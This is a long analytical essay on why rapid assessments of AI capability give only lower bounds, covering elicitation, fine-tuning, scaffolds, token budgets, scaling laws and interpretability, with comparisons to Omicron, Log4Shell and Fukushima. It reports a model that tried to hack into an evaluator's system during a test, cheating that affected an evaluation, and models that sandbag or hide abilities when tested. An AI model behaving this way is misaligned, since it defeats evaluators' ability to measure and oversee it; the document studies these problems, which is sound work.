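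The time that careful review takes may be the worst problem for a rapid assessment. AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may make it hard to do the checking that a high-confidence evaluation requires, and adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that wants an answer within days may have to use scores that nobody has fully checked, leaving it with no upper bound and an uncertain lower bound.

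A model's attempt to cheat on a test can reveal an ability that its score doesn't reflect. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. The correct score for the task was zero, but AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less carefully built system, which is relevant to assessing the model's danger.

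A genuine success can show less than it appears to. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a system answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, testers can expect about the same score on similar questions, but real attacks don't come from a standard set. Test programs usually contain a flaw, and the model is told where to send its input, whereas an attacker on a real network has to find out where to look while defenders may be watching.

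The version under test may also differ from the one the public can use. In an exercise described in August 2026, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests. This is the right way to measure capability, but the results would overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the filters on. Anyone who reports a score as a lower bound therefore has to state the task, the environment and the safeguards.

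### Were the early counts of Omicron and Log4Shell any different?

Assessors of the earlier emergencies also had lower bounds. The number of countries that had detected Omicron was a minimum for the number that had it, because a country that did little sequencing could have had the variant for weeks without reporting a case. Any early list of products containing Log4j was also a minimum. WHO and CISA could act on such figures, which raises the question of why an AI agency could not.

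A lower bound on what a model can do is enough to justify starting to protect people. If a model has broken into a well-defended network once, and the success was genuine, defenders should act without waiting to learn what else it can do. But a lower bound doesn't show how much more dangerous the model could be.

Assessors could estimate how common Omicron was by sampling. The new lineage appeared in 29 of 32 routine samples from Gauteng. If those samples were representative, its true share among such samples was probably between 75% and 98%. This estimate had an upper bound as well as a lower one, and more sequencing would have brought the two closer together.

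Sampling works here because the share of infections is an average over a population. Capability is a maximum over set-ups, and a random sample can miss it entirely. If testers could draw ten set-ups at random from *E* and all ten failed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 26% of set-ups work, but an attacker needs only one that does. In practice, testers can't draw at random from *E*, because it contains set-ups that nobody has thought of yet.

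The list of products affected by Log4Shell was incomplete, but analysts could score the flaw's severity from how it worked, before anyone knew who was exposed. By contrast, an AI developer may have a complete list of a model's customers and still not know what the model can do.

So the objection is correct that other fields also work with lower bounds. AI testing differs because more searching doesn't bring an upper figure down to meet the lower one.

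### What an upper bound would require

Although *C*(*T*) ≤ *C*(*E*) is a point of logic, failures are still useful evidence of what a model can't do. Hardly anyone believes that a brilliant prompt would turn GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, into a competent hacker. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses GPT-2 as its example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and argues that developers can claim a model is unable to do harm if they show a safety margin large enough to allow for better scaffolds later. If a model fails every step of a task by a wide margin, one good prompt probably won't enable it to complete the task. But a capability jump raises the alarm because the model is close to the dangerous level or already past it, so there may be no such margin.

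Fine-tuning offers a more direct route. If training on a task brings out everything that a model can do, the score afterwards should be close to the maximum. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind this reasoning and concludes that whether elicitation works is a messy empirical question. Taken together with the experiments on hidden abilities, its analysis suggests five conditions:

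1. The testers have examples as good as the model's best work, or can reliably tell good attempts from bad ones. This fails when the model is better than its teachers, or when its best strategy is one that no human would use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate those experts could have made them worse.
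2. The training tasks resemble the dangerous task closely enough that whatever holds the model back on one also holds it back on the other. The evidence conflicts here. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training carried over between kinds of problem, but Taylor and colleagues found that training on other test tasks didn't restore performance.
3. The training itself works. A model may need more examples than the testers have, or may settle into a mediocre strategy and stay there.
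4. The test includes the tools, scaffolds and computing budget that an attacker would have. Fine-tuning alone says nothing about what the model could do with a debugger.
5. The model, and the methods available for getting more out of it, stay as they were during the test. This fails if somebody publishes a better scaffold. If the weights leak, the developer also loses the chance to test again and withdraw the model.

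Cyber tests come closest to meeting the first condition. Testers have many known exploits to use as examples, and a computer can check whether an attack worked. But Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can train a model on examples of a kind of vulnerability that no human has discovered. Biology is harder to test because testers can't ethically watch an amateur try to build a weapon, so they have to use substitutes such as exam questions about the steps involved.

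Meeting the conditions within days would also take preparation. A developer with examples ready and the model on its own machines could fine-tune it quickly, but an outside agency that can only send requests to the model usually can't.

### As much effort as an attacker would make

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set a less demanding standard. They say testers should look for the performance that someone could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. This replaces *E* with a smaller set *A*, the set-ups that a particular kind of attacker could manage. Testers don't have to try everything in *A*. If they do at least as well as its best member, so that *C*(*T*) ≥ *C*(*A*), their score is an upper bound on what that attacker can achieve.

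This aim is realistic when the attackers are weak. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors would probably outnumber these terrorists and be more skilled. Testers can also have other advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. These advantages last only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, because a thief could also fine-tune the model or remove its safety training.

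The aim is much less realistic for strong attackers. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could match a state's resources, and note that what states can do is secret, so testers wouldn't know what they had to match. If anyone can download a model's weights, testers would have to keep up with everybody who experiments with it. The standard also covers only human attackers, but a system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found.

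Developers and governments still have to say which attackers they mean. According to AISI, attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's promise to scale its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers. It gave the promise 75% on that criterion, partly because the developer hadn't specified what resources it assumed those attackers would have.

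DeepMind's wording also leaves testers with only an estimate of what an attacker could do, because testers who make an effort comparable to the attacker's may end up slightly ahead or slightly behind. To get an upper bound, they would have to try harder than the attacker. Shah and colleagues consider this but think it is probably too conservative to be a good use of effort. They acknowledge that there will always be some further way to improve a model's score, and that how much elicitation is enough remains an open question.

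Their doubt about the cost makes sense for routine testing, where a developer has many models and many risks to cover. The extra effort looks easier to justify in an emergency, with one model and one urgent question. Suppose the agency that wanted to tell banks with good defences that they needn't act had tested the model with more effort and better access than any small criminal group could manage. It could then tell those banks that such a group was unlikely to break in using that model. It couldn't promise the same about a hostile state, and it would have to date its advice.

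## Abilities that surface after the assessment

Suppose the agency gives the banks its dated advice, and six months later a small criminal group uses the model to break into one of them. The testers may have overlooked an available set-up. Somebody may have published a better scaffold since the test, or trained the model further. Or the model may have performed below its ability during the test. Better testing would have prevented only some of these problems.

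| Kind of ability | Why the assessment missed it | Could more testing at the time have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody tried a set-up that was already available | Yes |
| Unlocked | The technique didn't exist yet, or the computation cost too much | Only if the testers had invented the technique or paid for the computation |
| Created | Somebody later trained the model to do something it couldn't do before | No, though testers could estimate how much training it would take |
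| Withheld | The model did worse in the test than it could have | Possibly |

An untested ability depends on a set-up that is in *E*, the full set of elicitation set-ups, but not in *T*, the ones the testers tried. An unlocked ability appears because *E* grows. Let *E*₀ be the set-ups available on the day of the assessment and *E*₁ those available six months later. If the old set-ups remain available, then *E*₀ ⊆ *E*₁, so *C*(*E*₀) ≤ *C*(*E*₁). Even testers who found the true maximum, *C*(*E*₀), would have no upper bound on *C*(*E*₁). As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, a better scaffold can force a developer to update its safeguards even if the model hasn't changed.

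When an ability is created, the weights change, but the model may keep its name. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints (versions of the weights saved at different times) of Claude Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer checkpoint was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges from start to finish. An accurate report on the older checkpoint could have misled readers about the newer one if they went only by the model's name.

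### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Further training can bring out an ability a model already had, so it is often hard to tell whether the training created the ability or unlocked it.

A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of words, so in principle it can produce nearly anything, including a proof that no mathematician has found. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, on a limited budget of attempts, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more frequent, and creation if it adds behaviours to the set.

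Whether testers find an ability can depend on how many attempts they make. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes ten will probably never see it succeed, but someone who later makes 30,000 probably will.

Reinforcement learning can quickly make such a rare success common. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its original behaviour. In Li and Liu's idealised account, the odds of answer *a* against answer *b* then change as follows:

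log [*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*)] = log [*p*₀(*a*) / *p*₀(*b*)] + [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)] / *β*

Here *p*₀ is an answer's probability before training, *q* its probability afterwards, *R* its reward, and *β* the strength of the limit. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model starts with a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. Training raises that chance to about 1.5% when *β* is 0.2 and to about 69% when *β* is 0.1. A benchmark would show an apparently sudden new ability, although the model could already do the task. In real training, the model would first have to produce the correct answer often enough for training to reward it.

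Other abilities are out of reach because they require a long series of unreliable steps. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. But if something checks each step and lets the model retry, it will need about 40 tries at individual steps. Li and Liu call this change barrier-crossing, and they count it as creation when search, tools or feedback make a previously unreachable result reachable.

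Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much information the training supplies. Before the model learns from each training example, they measure how many bits it would take to record the right answer, given the model's predictions. A surprising answer takes more bits than an expected one. They add up the bits for all *n* examples and subtract what *n* new examples would take with the finished model:

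EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

ℓ₁ is the number of bits for the first example, and so on, and *L* is the finished model's average for new examples. If four examples take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model still needs 0.5 bits for each new one, the excess description length is 5 − 2 = 3 bits.

Eliciting a skill the model already has should take few bits of information, because the examples only have to indicate which skill to use. The desired response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which. Teaching a new skill takes more information, because the examples have to cover what the model lacks. If a task depends on 100 separate concepts and each example shows one of them at random, it will take about 519 examples on average to cover them all.

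Donoway and colleagues preview experiments, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, that fit this account. During elicitation, each additional example supplied less information than the one before, whereas during teaching the amount per example rose at first. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand reduced the information it needed for the new task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. An ability that this year's model would have to be taught might therefore need only light elicitation in next year's, if the developer has taught the new model something related for harmless reasons.

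This method covers only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples with answers, and its results depend on how the training works. An assessor also can't use it to identify a latent ability before any training, because models with and without the ability may get identical scores at that point.

### A fine-tune of a few hundred bytes

A very light fine-tune is a hard case, because it changes the weights but may add almost nothing to them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests how light a fine-tune can be. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap.

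At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, or about four sentences of text. That is too little for a course in network intrusion, so if changing 100 parameters made a model good at breaking into networks, most of the skill must have been in the model already. The argument is weaker for 10,000 parameters, which can hold 40 kilobytes, or about a long magazine article. Some of the gain may not be skill. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model quickly learns the format of the answers, which can raise its score without making it better at the task.

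Whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or created it can depend on whether we judge by how much information the training added or by whether sampling could have found the ability beforehand. A tester without the password to one of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models could make thousands of attempts and see nothing impressive. If the budget covers only sampling, a fine-tune that brings out the hidden ability looks like creation. But one good training example was often enough to bring out most of the ability, which suggests elicitation. The two tests agree if the budget includes a little training, as Li and Liu's definition allows.

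For an assessor, an ability counts as unlocked if someone could reach it from the original weights within a stated budget of attempts, tools and training, and as created if they would need more. By this rule, a light fine-tune usually unlocks an ability. The distinction matters because people with few resources may be able to reach a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes much more data. Donoway and colleagues expect this data requirement to be a higher and more predictable barrier, so an assessor can say more about it in advance.

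### What later techniques have added

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) mentions numerous cases in which people brought out latent abilities in models, "sometimes long after initial release". The best-known attempt to quantify such gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviews post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These include teaching it to use tools, improving its prompts, building scaffolds, choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

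A gain of five points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of five points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how much more computation the initial training would have needed to match the improvement from each enhancement. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with an enhancement as one trained with *C*′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those questions was more than 20.

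| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training computation) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (using tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting (showing solved examples) | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
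| LATS (a scaffold for agents) | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Verification (picking the best of 100 answers) | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human preferences) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of their figures are minimums, and the gains are often narrow, as the last row shows. Some of the enhancements they list involve substantial training, so they may create new abilities rather than unlock existing ones. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so adding the 2023 gains to a 2026 score would count some of them twice.

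More recently, researchers have begun to automate the improvement of scaffolds, which many of them call harnesses. *StarHarness* (2026) developed a scaffold using GPT-5.4, then ran other models in it without adjusting it for them. On ITBench, a benchmark of IT work, GPT-5.5's score rose from 50.8% to 78.7%. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 25.6% to 70.0%, well above GPT-5.5's original score. Across three benchmarks, every model improved, by 10.7 to 46.3 percentage points.

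*SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) reports a similar reversal on spreadsheet tasks, where GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.776 in an improved scaffold and the much larger GPT-5.5 scored 0.762 in a basic one. But on most of the project's six datasets, the existing scaffold was already good enough or optimisation changed very little.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) objects that some researchers search for a better scaffold on the same benchmark they use to report its final score, so the scaffold may suit only those tasks. It also cites work in which automatic improvement didn't reliably beat repeated attempts on the same budget. If repeated attempts do as well, an assessor could have found the ability with the old scaffold by trying more often.

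Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested this by comparing old and improved scaffolds over many attempts at each task. On LawBench, which asks a model to identify the criminal charges in a case, the improved scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on a single attempt by 25 points, to 16 points above the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the old scaffold. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the smaller model solved 53 in the old scaffold and 56 in the new one, while the larger model solved 60. Most of the improvement came from the smaller model succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve.

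More attempts wouldn't have helped with another of their examples, a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold's second search repeated the question, and in 128 attempts it never reached the text about the producer, George Litto. The improved scaffold searched for what the first search had found. It reached the text in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. Li and Liu would presumably call this creation, because the new scaffold reached information the old one couldn't. An assessor should still treat it as an unlocked ability, since anyone with the same weights can copy the scaffold.

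The improved scaffolds helped less on the hardest questions in that benchmark. Within 128 attempts they solved 71% to 73% of them, compared with 71% for the old scaffold and 78% for a larger model. They helped more on hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, raising the share solved from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

None of these benchmarks measures dangerous work, but AISI's results on computing budgets come closer because they include hacking. *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed a cyber range that would take a human expert around 20 hours until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

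Larger token budgets cost more, so falling prices can put an ability within more people's reach without any new invention. If the price of a token fell by a factor of 20, a criminal who could previously afford 2.5 million tokens could afford 50 million. On AISI's estimates, a model with unchanged weights could then do two working days' worth of hacking for that person instead of two hours' worth. A rich state could have afforded the same ability from the start.

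The token budget of a test also affects how fast progress appears. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An agency that plans from tests with small token budgets is therefore more likely to experience an AI capability jump, because it has underestimated both the current level and the rate of change.

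### Published evaluations lag behind the models in use

In an emergency, officials without their own test results will turn to published ones. The *Frontier Lag* audit, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, suggests that these will often be out of date. They identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Where they could, they compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

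The median paper tested models 10.45 index points behind the best. That is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The gap doesn't include the delay between testing and publication, so the results are even more out of date by the time people read them.

The size of the gap is less certain than the sample suggests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was examined gave the date of testing, so the auditors had to estimate many dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. That figure doesn't depend on estimated dates, but researchers who report dates may choose models more carefully.

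Much of this gap comes from newer or more expensive models, so it doesn't show that abilities surfaced late in the old ones. To judge that, a reader would need to know how the models were set up, which papers often leave out. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An official who reads that "AI fails" at a task may not be able to tell whether the researchers tried a current model, or even turned on an old one's reasoning mode.

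The auditors didn't repeat any of the tests with better models or set-ups, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. The best available system may still fail at some tasks.

### Abilities a model withholds

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, when it scores below its ability in response to being tested. "Deliberately" doesn't have to imply human-like intention, because the practical problem is only that the model would do better outside the test. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so evidence of awareness isn't evidence of underperformance.

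There is no agreed figure for how often ordinary models hide an ability or recognise that they are being tested. The experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues show how often testers can recover an ability that researchers deliberately hid, but not how often commercial models hide one. Rates of evaluation awareness are hard to generalise because some tests look far more artificial than others.

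Pathogens and reactor fuel can't detect that they are being tested, although a virus can behave differently in a dish than in a person, and a reactor's operators can mislead an inspector. The closest precedents for AI are engineered products, such as the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Investigators exposed this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A similar comparison for AI would require records of ordinary use, which outside assessors usually don't have.

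### After a developer releases the weights

If a developer runs a model only on its own machines, it can respond to a late discovery by testing the model again, tightening its filters, restricting access or withdrawing it. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies or control what people build around them. The weights of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, two of the models that Kim and colleagues improved, are public, so the researchers needed no help from OpenAI or Alibaba.

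Further training is also cheap compared with the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Some of the fine-tuning they reviewed used about 0.01% as much computation as the model's original training, a share that would cost about $5,000 for GPT-4.

When a software flaw is discovered late, a patch is a partial remedy because the owners of vulnerable machines have a good reason to install it. Many owners were slow to update Log4j, but they were at least the ones at risk. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

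Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The buffer for a hosted model needs to cover only the improvements people might make before the next test, while the buffer for published weights needs to cover any improvement someone might invent for as long as the model remains useful. Publishing weights does let many more people look for hidden abilities, so these may be found sooner, but attackers can find them too.

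### Late discoveries in the earlier emergencies

Late discovery alone doesn't set AI apart, because it happened in the precedents too. Log4j's developers added the vulnerable feature in 2013, and it was in public code for eight years, a long time by the standards of AI research, before the Alibaba engineer reported it. At Fukushima, the operator confirmed only in May 2011, about two months after the tsunami, that fuel in the reactor cores had melted. Omicron kept evolving after WHO named it, and its descendants spread around the world in 2022.

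But Log4Shell and the melted fuel were hidden dangers that already existed. Anyone who called that version of Log4j safe in 2015 was wrong at the time. An agency that says in January that a small criminal group can't break into banks with a certain model may be right then and wrong by July, because somebody can make an existing model more dangerous by inventing a better scaffold.

A technique developed after an AI model is assessed can change what kind of harm is possible. Attackers can also improve their methods for exploiting a software flaw, and a better exploit for Log4Shell might have reached more machines. But analysts had given that flaw the maximum score because an attacker could already run their own code on a vulnerable machine. They had allowed for the worst an attacker could do to each machine, so later improvements mostly affected how many machines were at risk.

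Viruses are a closer match. WHO's first judgement of Omicron could be right about the original lineage and wrong about its descendants, so any advice based on it needed an expiry date, as advice about an AI model does. The two differ mainly in how quickly the changes happen and how easy they are to see. New virus lineages arise through chance mutations and have to spread from person to person, and health agencies can track their changed genomes by sequencing samples from patients. Somebody can design a scaffold for an AI model and share it with thousands of people overnight, without changing the model's weights. A developer that hosts a model could look for new abilities in its usage records, much as health agencies sequence samples, but if people run downloaded weights on their own machines, nobody collects those records.

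## No physical model from which to compute what a system can do

Testers can't try every current elicitation set-up or any of next year's. They could still give the banks sound advice if they could calculate from an AI model's weights what it can do, as a nuclear engineer can calculate how long a reactor will take to boil dry. Such a calculation can supply a figure that nobody has measured, but it needs a causal model, which is an account of how one quantity produces another.

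### How long a reactor takes to boil dry

When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops almost at once, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. In the 1940s, the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out an approximate formula for this decay heat:

*P* / *P*₀ = 0.0622 × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *r*)⁻⁰·²]

*P*₀ is the reactor's full power, *P* the heat it still produces, *t* the number of seconds since shutdown, and *r* the number of seconds it ran before shutdown. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had a full thermal power of 1,380 megawatts (MW). If it had run for a year, the formula gives 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032) an hour after shutdown, which is about 1% of full power, or roughly 14 MW.

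Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.3 megajoules at ordinary pressure, and about 1.5 at the high pressure inside a working reactor. So 14 MW will boil off between 20 and 35 tonnes of water an hour. If all cooling fails an hour after shutdown, with 60 tonnes of water above the fuel, the water will drop to the top of the fuel in two to three and a half hours, allowing for the gradual fall in decay heat. The exposed fuel will then overheat and begin to melt.

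This estimate requires only the reactor's power rating, the elapsed time and a rough figure for the amount of water. How long the reactor had been running hardly matters. The answer would be 13.6 MW if it had run for six months instead of one year, and 14.3 MW if it had run for two years.

On the evening of 11 March 2011, a gauge at Unit 1 showed water about 20 cm above the top of the fuel. According to later reconstructions, the top of the fuel had by then been exposed for hours and the fuel was already melting. Anyone who knew that cooling had stopped and had done the calculation would have had good reason to distrust the gauge. But the managers in the plant's emergency centre believed a backup cooling system was still running, so they had the wrong input for the calculation.

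### What Omicron's genome and Log4j's code revealed

Omicron's genome also let scientists predict, before they could measure it, that antibodies would work less well against the variant. The virus attaches to human cells with a surface protein called spike, and many protective antibodies work by binding to spike. Omicron had more than 30 changes in this protein, about half of them in the region that binds to the cell. Laboratories had already made thousands of versions of that region, each with a single change, and measured which antibodies could still bind to them. Omicron had changes at positions 417, 484 and 501, as did Beta, an earlier variant that antibodies neutralised poorly.

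Scientists therefore expected in late November that Omicron would partly escape existing immunity. On 7 December, a laboratory in Durban reported the first tests with live virus. In a small set of blood samples, antibodies from vaccinated people neutralised Omicron about 40 times less well than they did an early form of the virus.

The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but unreliable about its size. Most earlier experiments had examined one mutation at a time, and the effects of several mutations don't simply add up. Omicron's mutation at position 498, for example, strengthens the spike protein's binding to cells mainly in combination with the mutation at 501. Antibody tests also don't measure other parts of the immune system, which continued to protect many people from severe illness.

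The cause of Log4Shell was visible in the source code. Log4j treated certain text inside a message as an instruction to look something up. If the text contained a server's address, Log4j could contact that server, fetch Java code from it and run it. An attacker only had to get such text into something the program logged, such as a username.

With this explanation, engineers could work out which versions had the flaw, which component to remove, and what to look for in network traffic. They could also check the explanation by sending the program a harmless message containing the address of their own server and seeing whether the program contacted it. If it did, any other machine with the same version and settings would do the same, so one successful test applied to thousands of machines.

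People can repeat an AI model's successful attack too, at least with the same model and enough attempts. But they can't identify the part of the weights that made the attack possible and work out from it which other networks are at risk.

### Scaling laws predict loss

AI developers do have formulas of their own. Language models begin their training by learning to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and their "loss" measures how badly they do it. A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which in simpler notation is:

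*L* = *L*₀ + *a* / *N*ᵅ + *b* / *D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L*₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. Researchers estimate *L*₀, *a*, *b*, *α* and *β* by training smaller models.

A formula that a DeepMind team published in 2022 predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, but not whether the model can break into a bank's computer systems. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, it predicts a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger, which takes a hundred times as much computation, should reduce the loss to about 1.81. This means that the smaller model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones, and the larger model as if it were choosing among six.

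Like the decay-heat formula, the scaling law for loss is an approximation in which one quantity falls as a power of another. Heat boils water at a known rate, so an engineer can use the decay heat to calculate how much water will boil off and when the fuel will be exposed. But nobody has an equally dependable way to predict what an AI model can do from its loss.

Even the loss is harder to predict than the formula suggests. Two influential studies, in 2020 and 2022, reached contradictory conclusions about whether parameters should grow faster than training data. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues found that a lot depends on hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate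 it accurately. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models.

The same paper relies on a more encouraging earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss tended to have the same capabilities, even when they differed in size or design. A developer could use this to recognise that a new model resembles one it has already tested, but not to predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will be able to do. The finding also concerns only pretraining, the initial training on text, and doesn't cover what later training, tools and larger computing budgets add.

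### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that performance on such a task is no better than random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the change might only appear sudden because of the choice of metric.

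To illustrate their argument, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Someone who looks only at complete answers will see almost no progress and then a leap, although accuracy on each token has improved steadily.

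This is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside the model from a sudden jump in scores. But a bank's risk still depends on the success rate for complete attacks, which does jump, because a break-in that goes wrong at the last step fails. The steadier measure would help only if assessors had chosen it beforehand, could predict how it would rise, and knew how successes at individual steps combine into a complete attack. If one kind of step is much harder than the rest, or the model can correct its own mistakes, *q*¹⁰ will misestimate the chance of a complete attack.

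So for rapid assessment, being able to predict task performance matters more than whether the curve is smooth. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed the simple relation between loss and performance that other researchers had proposed. On some of the other 28, performance fell as models improved at predicting text, or rose and then fell. Results on the rest were too noisy to interpret, had no trend, or showed a sudden breakthrough.

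A different choice of experiment could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, performance went up and down in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models had too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss can matter too. On one reading task, the training data that seemed better when researchers measured loss on web pages seemed worse when they measured it on computer code.

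The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and a fairly simple formula, so it isn't a general success rate for predicting AI, and most of the irregular tasks weren't examples of sudden emergence. The paper acknowledges that better techniques may overcome the problem, as they did when neural networks were hard to train. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed simple power laws under controlled conditions, but adds that real training pipelines frequently break such patterns. Some researchers try to avoid this by predicting the loss first and then using it to predict the task score, or by separating out the tasks that are easier to predict.

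Better metrics have reduced the disagreement over emergence but have not produced reliable forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that predicting task performance remains difficult even with carefully chosen metrics, and replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that takes in more information. Such a network might eventually forecast well, but researchers would still have to show that it works on dangerous tasks, for which there are fewer past results to learn from.

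### What researchers can read from the weights

A more direct approach would be to look inside the model. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its output, and in very small models it has come close to the kind of explanation that Log4j's source code provides. In 2023, researchers worked out how a tiny network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network turned the numbers into waves and combined them using rules from trigonometry. It handled only numbers from 0 to 112, so the researchers could compare their explanation with its behaviour on all 12,769 possible questions.

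Researchers can identify some of the concepts a large model uses. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model read code with security flaws. Strengthening the pattern made the model write flawed code. This is evidence that the model can represent such flaws, but recognising a flaw is only a small part of breaking into a network.

Anthropic's researchers later traced how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered Sacramento, as they had predicted. This intervention makes the finding causal. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it could take hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words.

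An assessor would need much more than an explanation of one answer. None of this work yields a list of a model's abilities, let alone the best score the model could reach under every set-up. If a search finds no pattern connected with hacking, the method may have missed one. Even a complete account of the weights would describe only part of the system, leaving out the debugger, the memory and the repeated attempts that turned failure into success for the imaginary tester.

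In other fields too, people can have access to every part of a system without understanding it. Log4j's code was public for eight years before anyone reported the flaw. But once an engineer had found the relevant lines, others could follow the explanation in an afternoon. A model's weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers that no person wrote, with no comments explaining what they are for.

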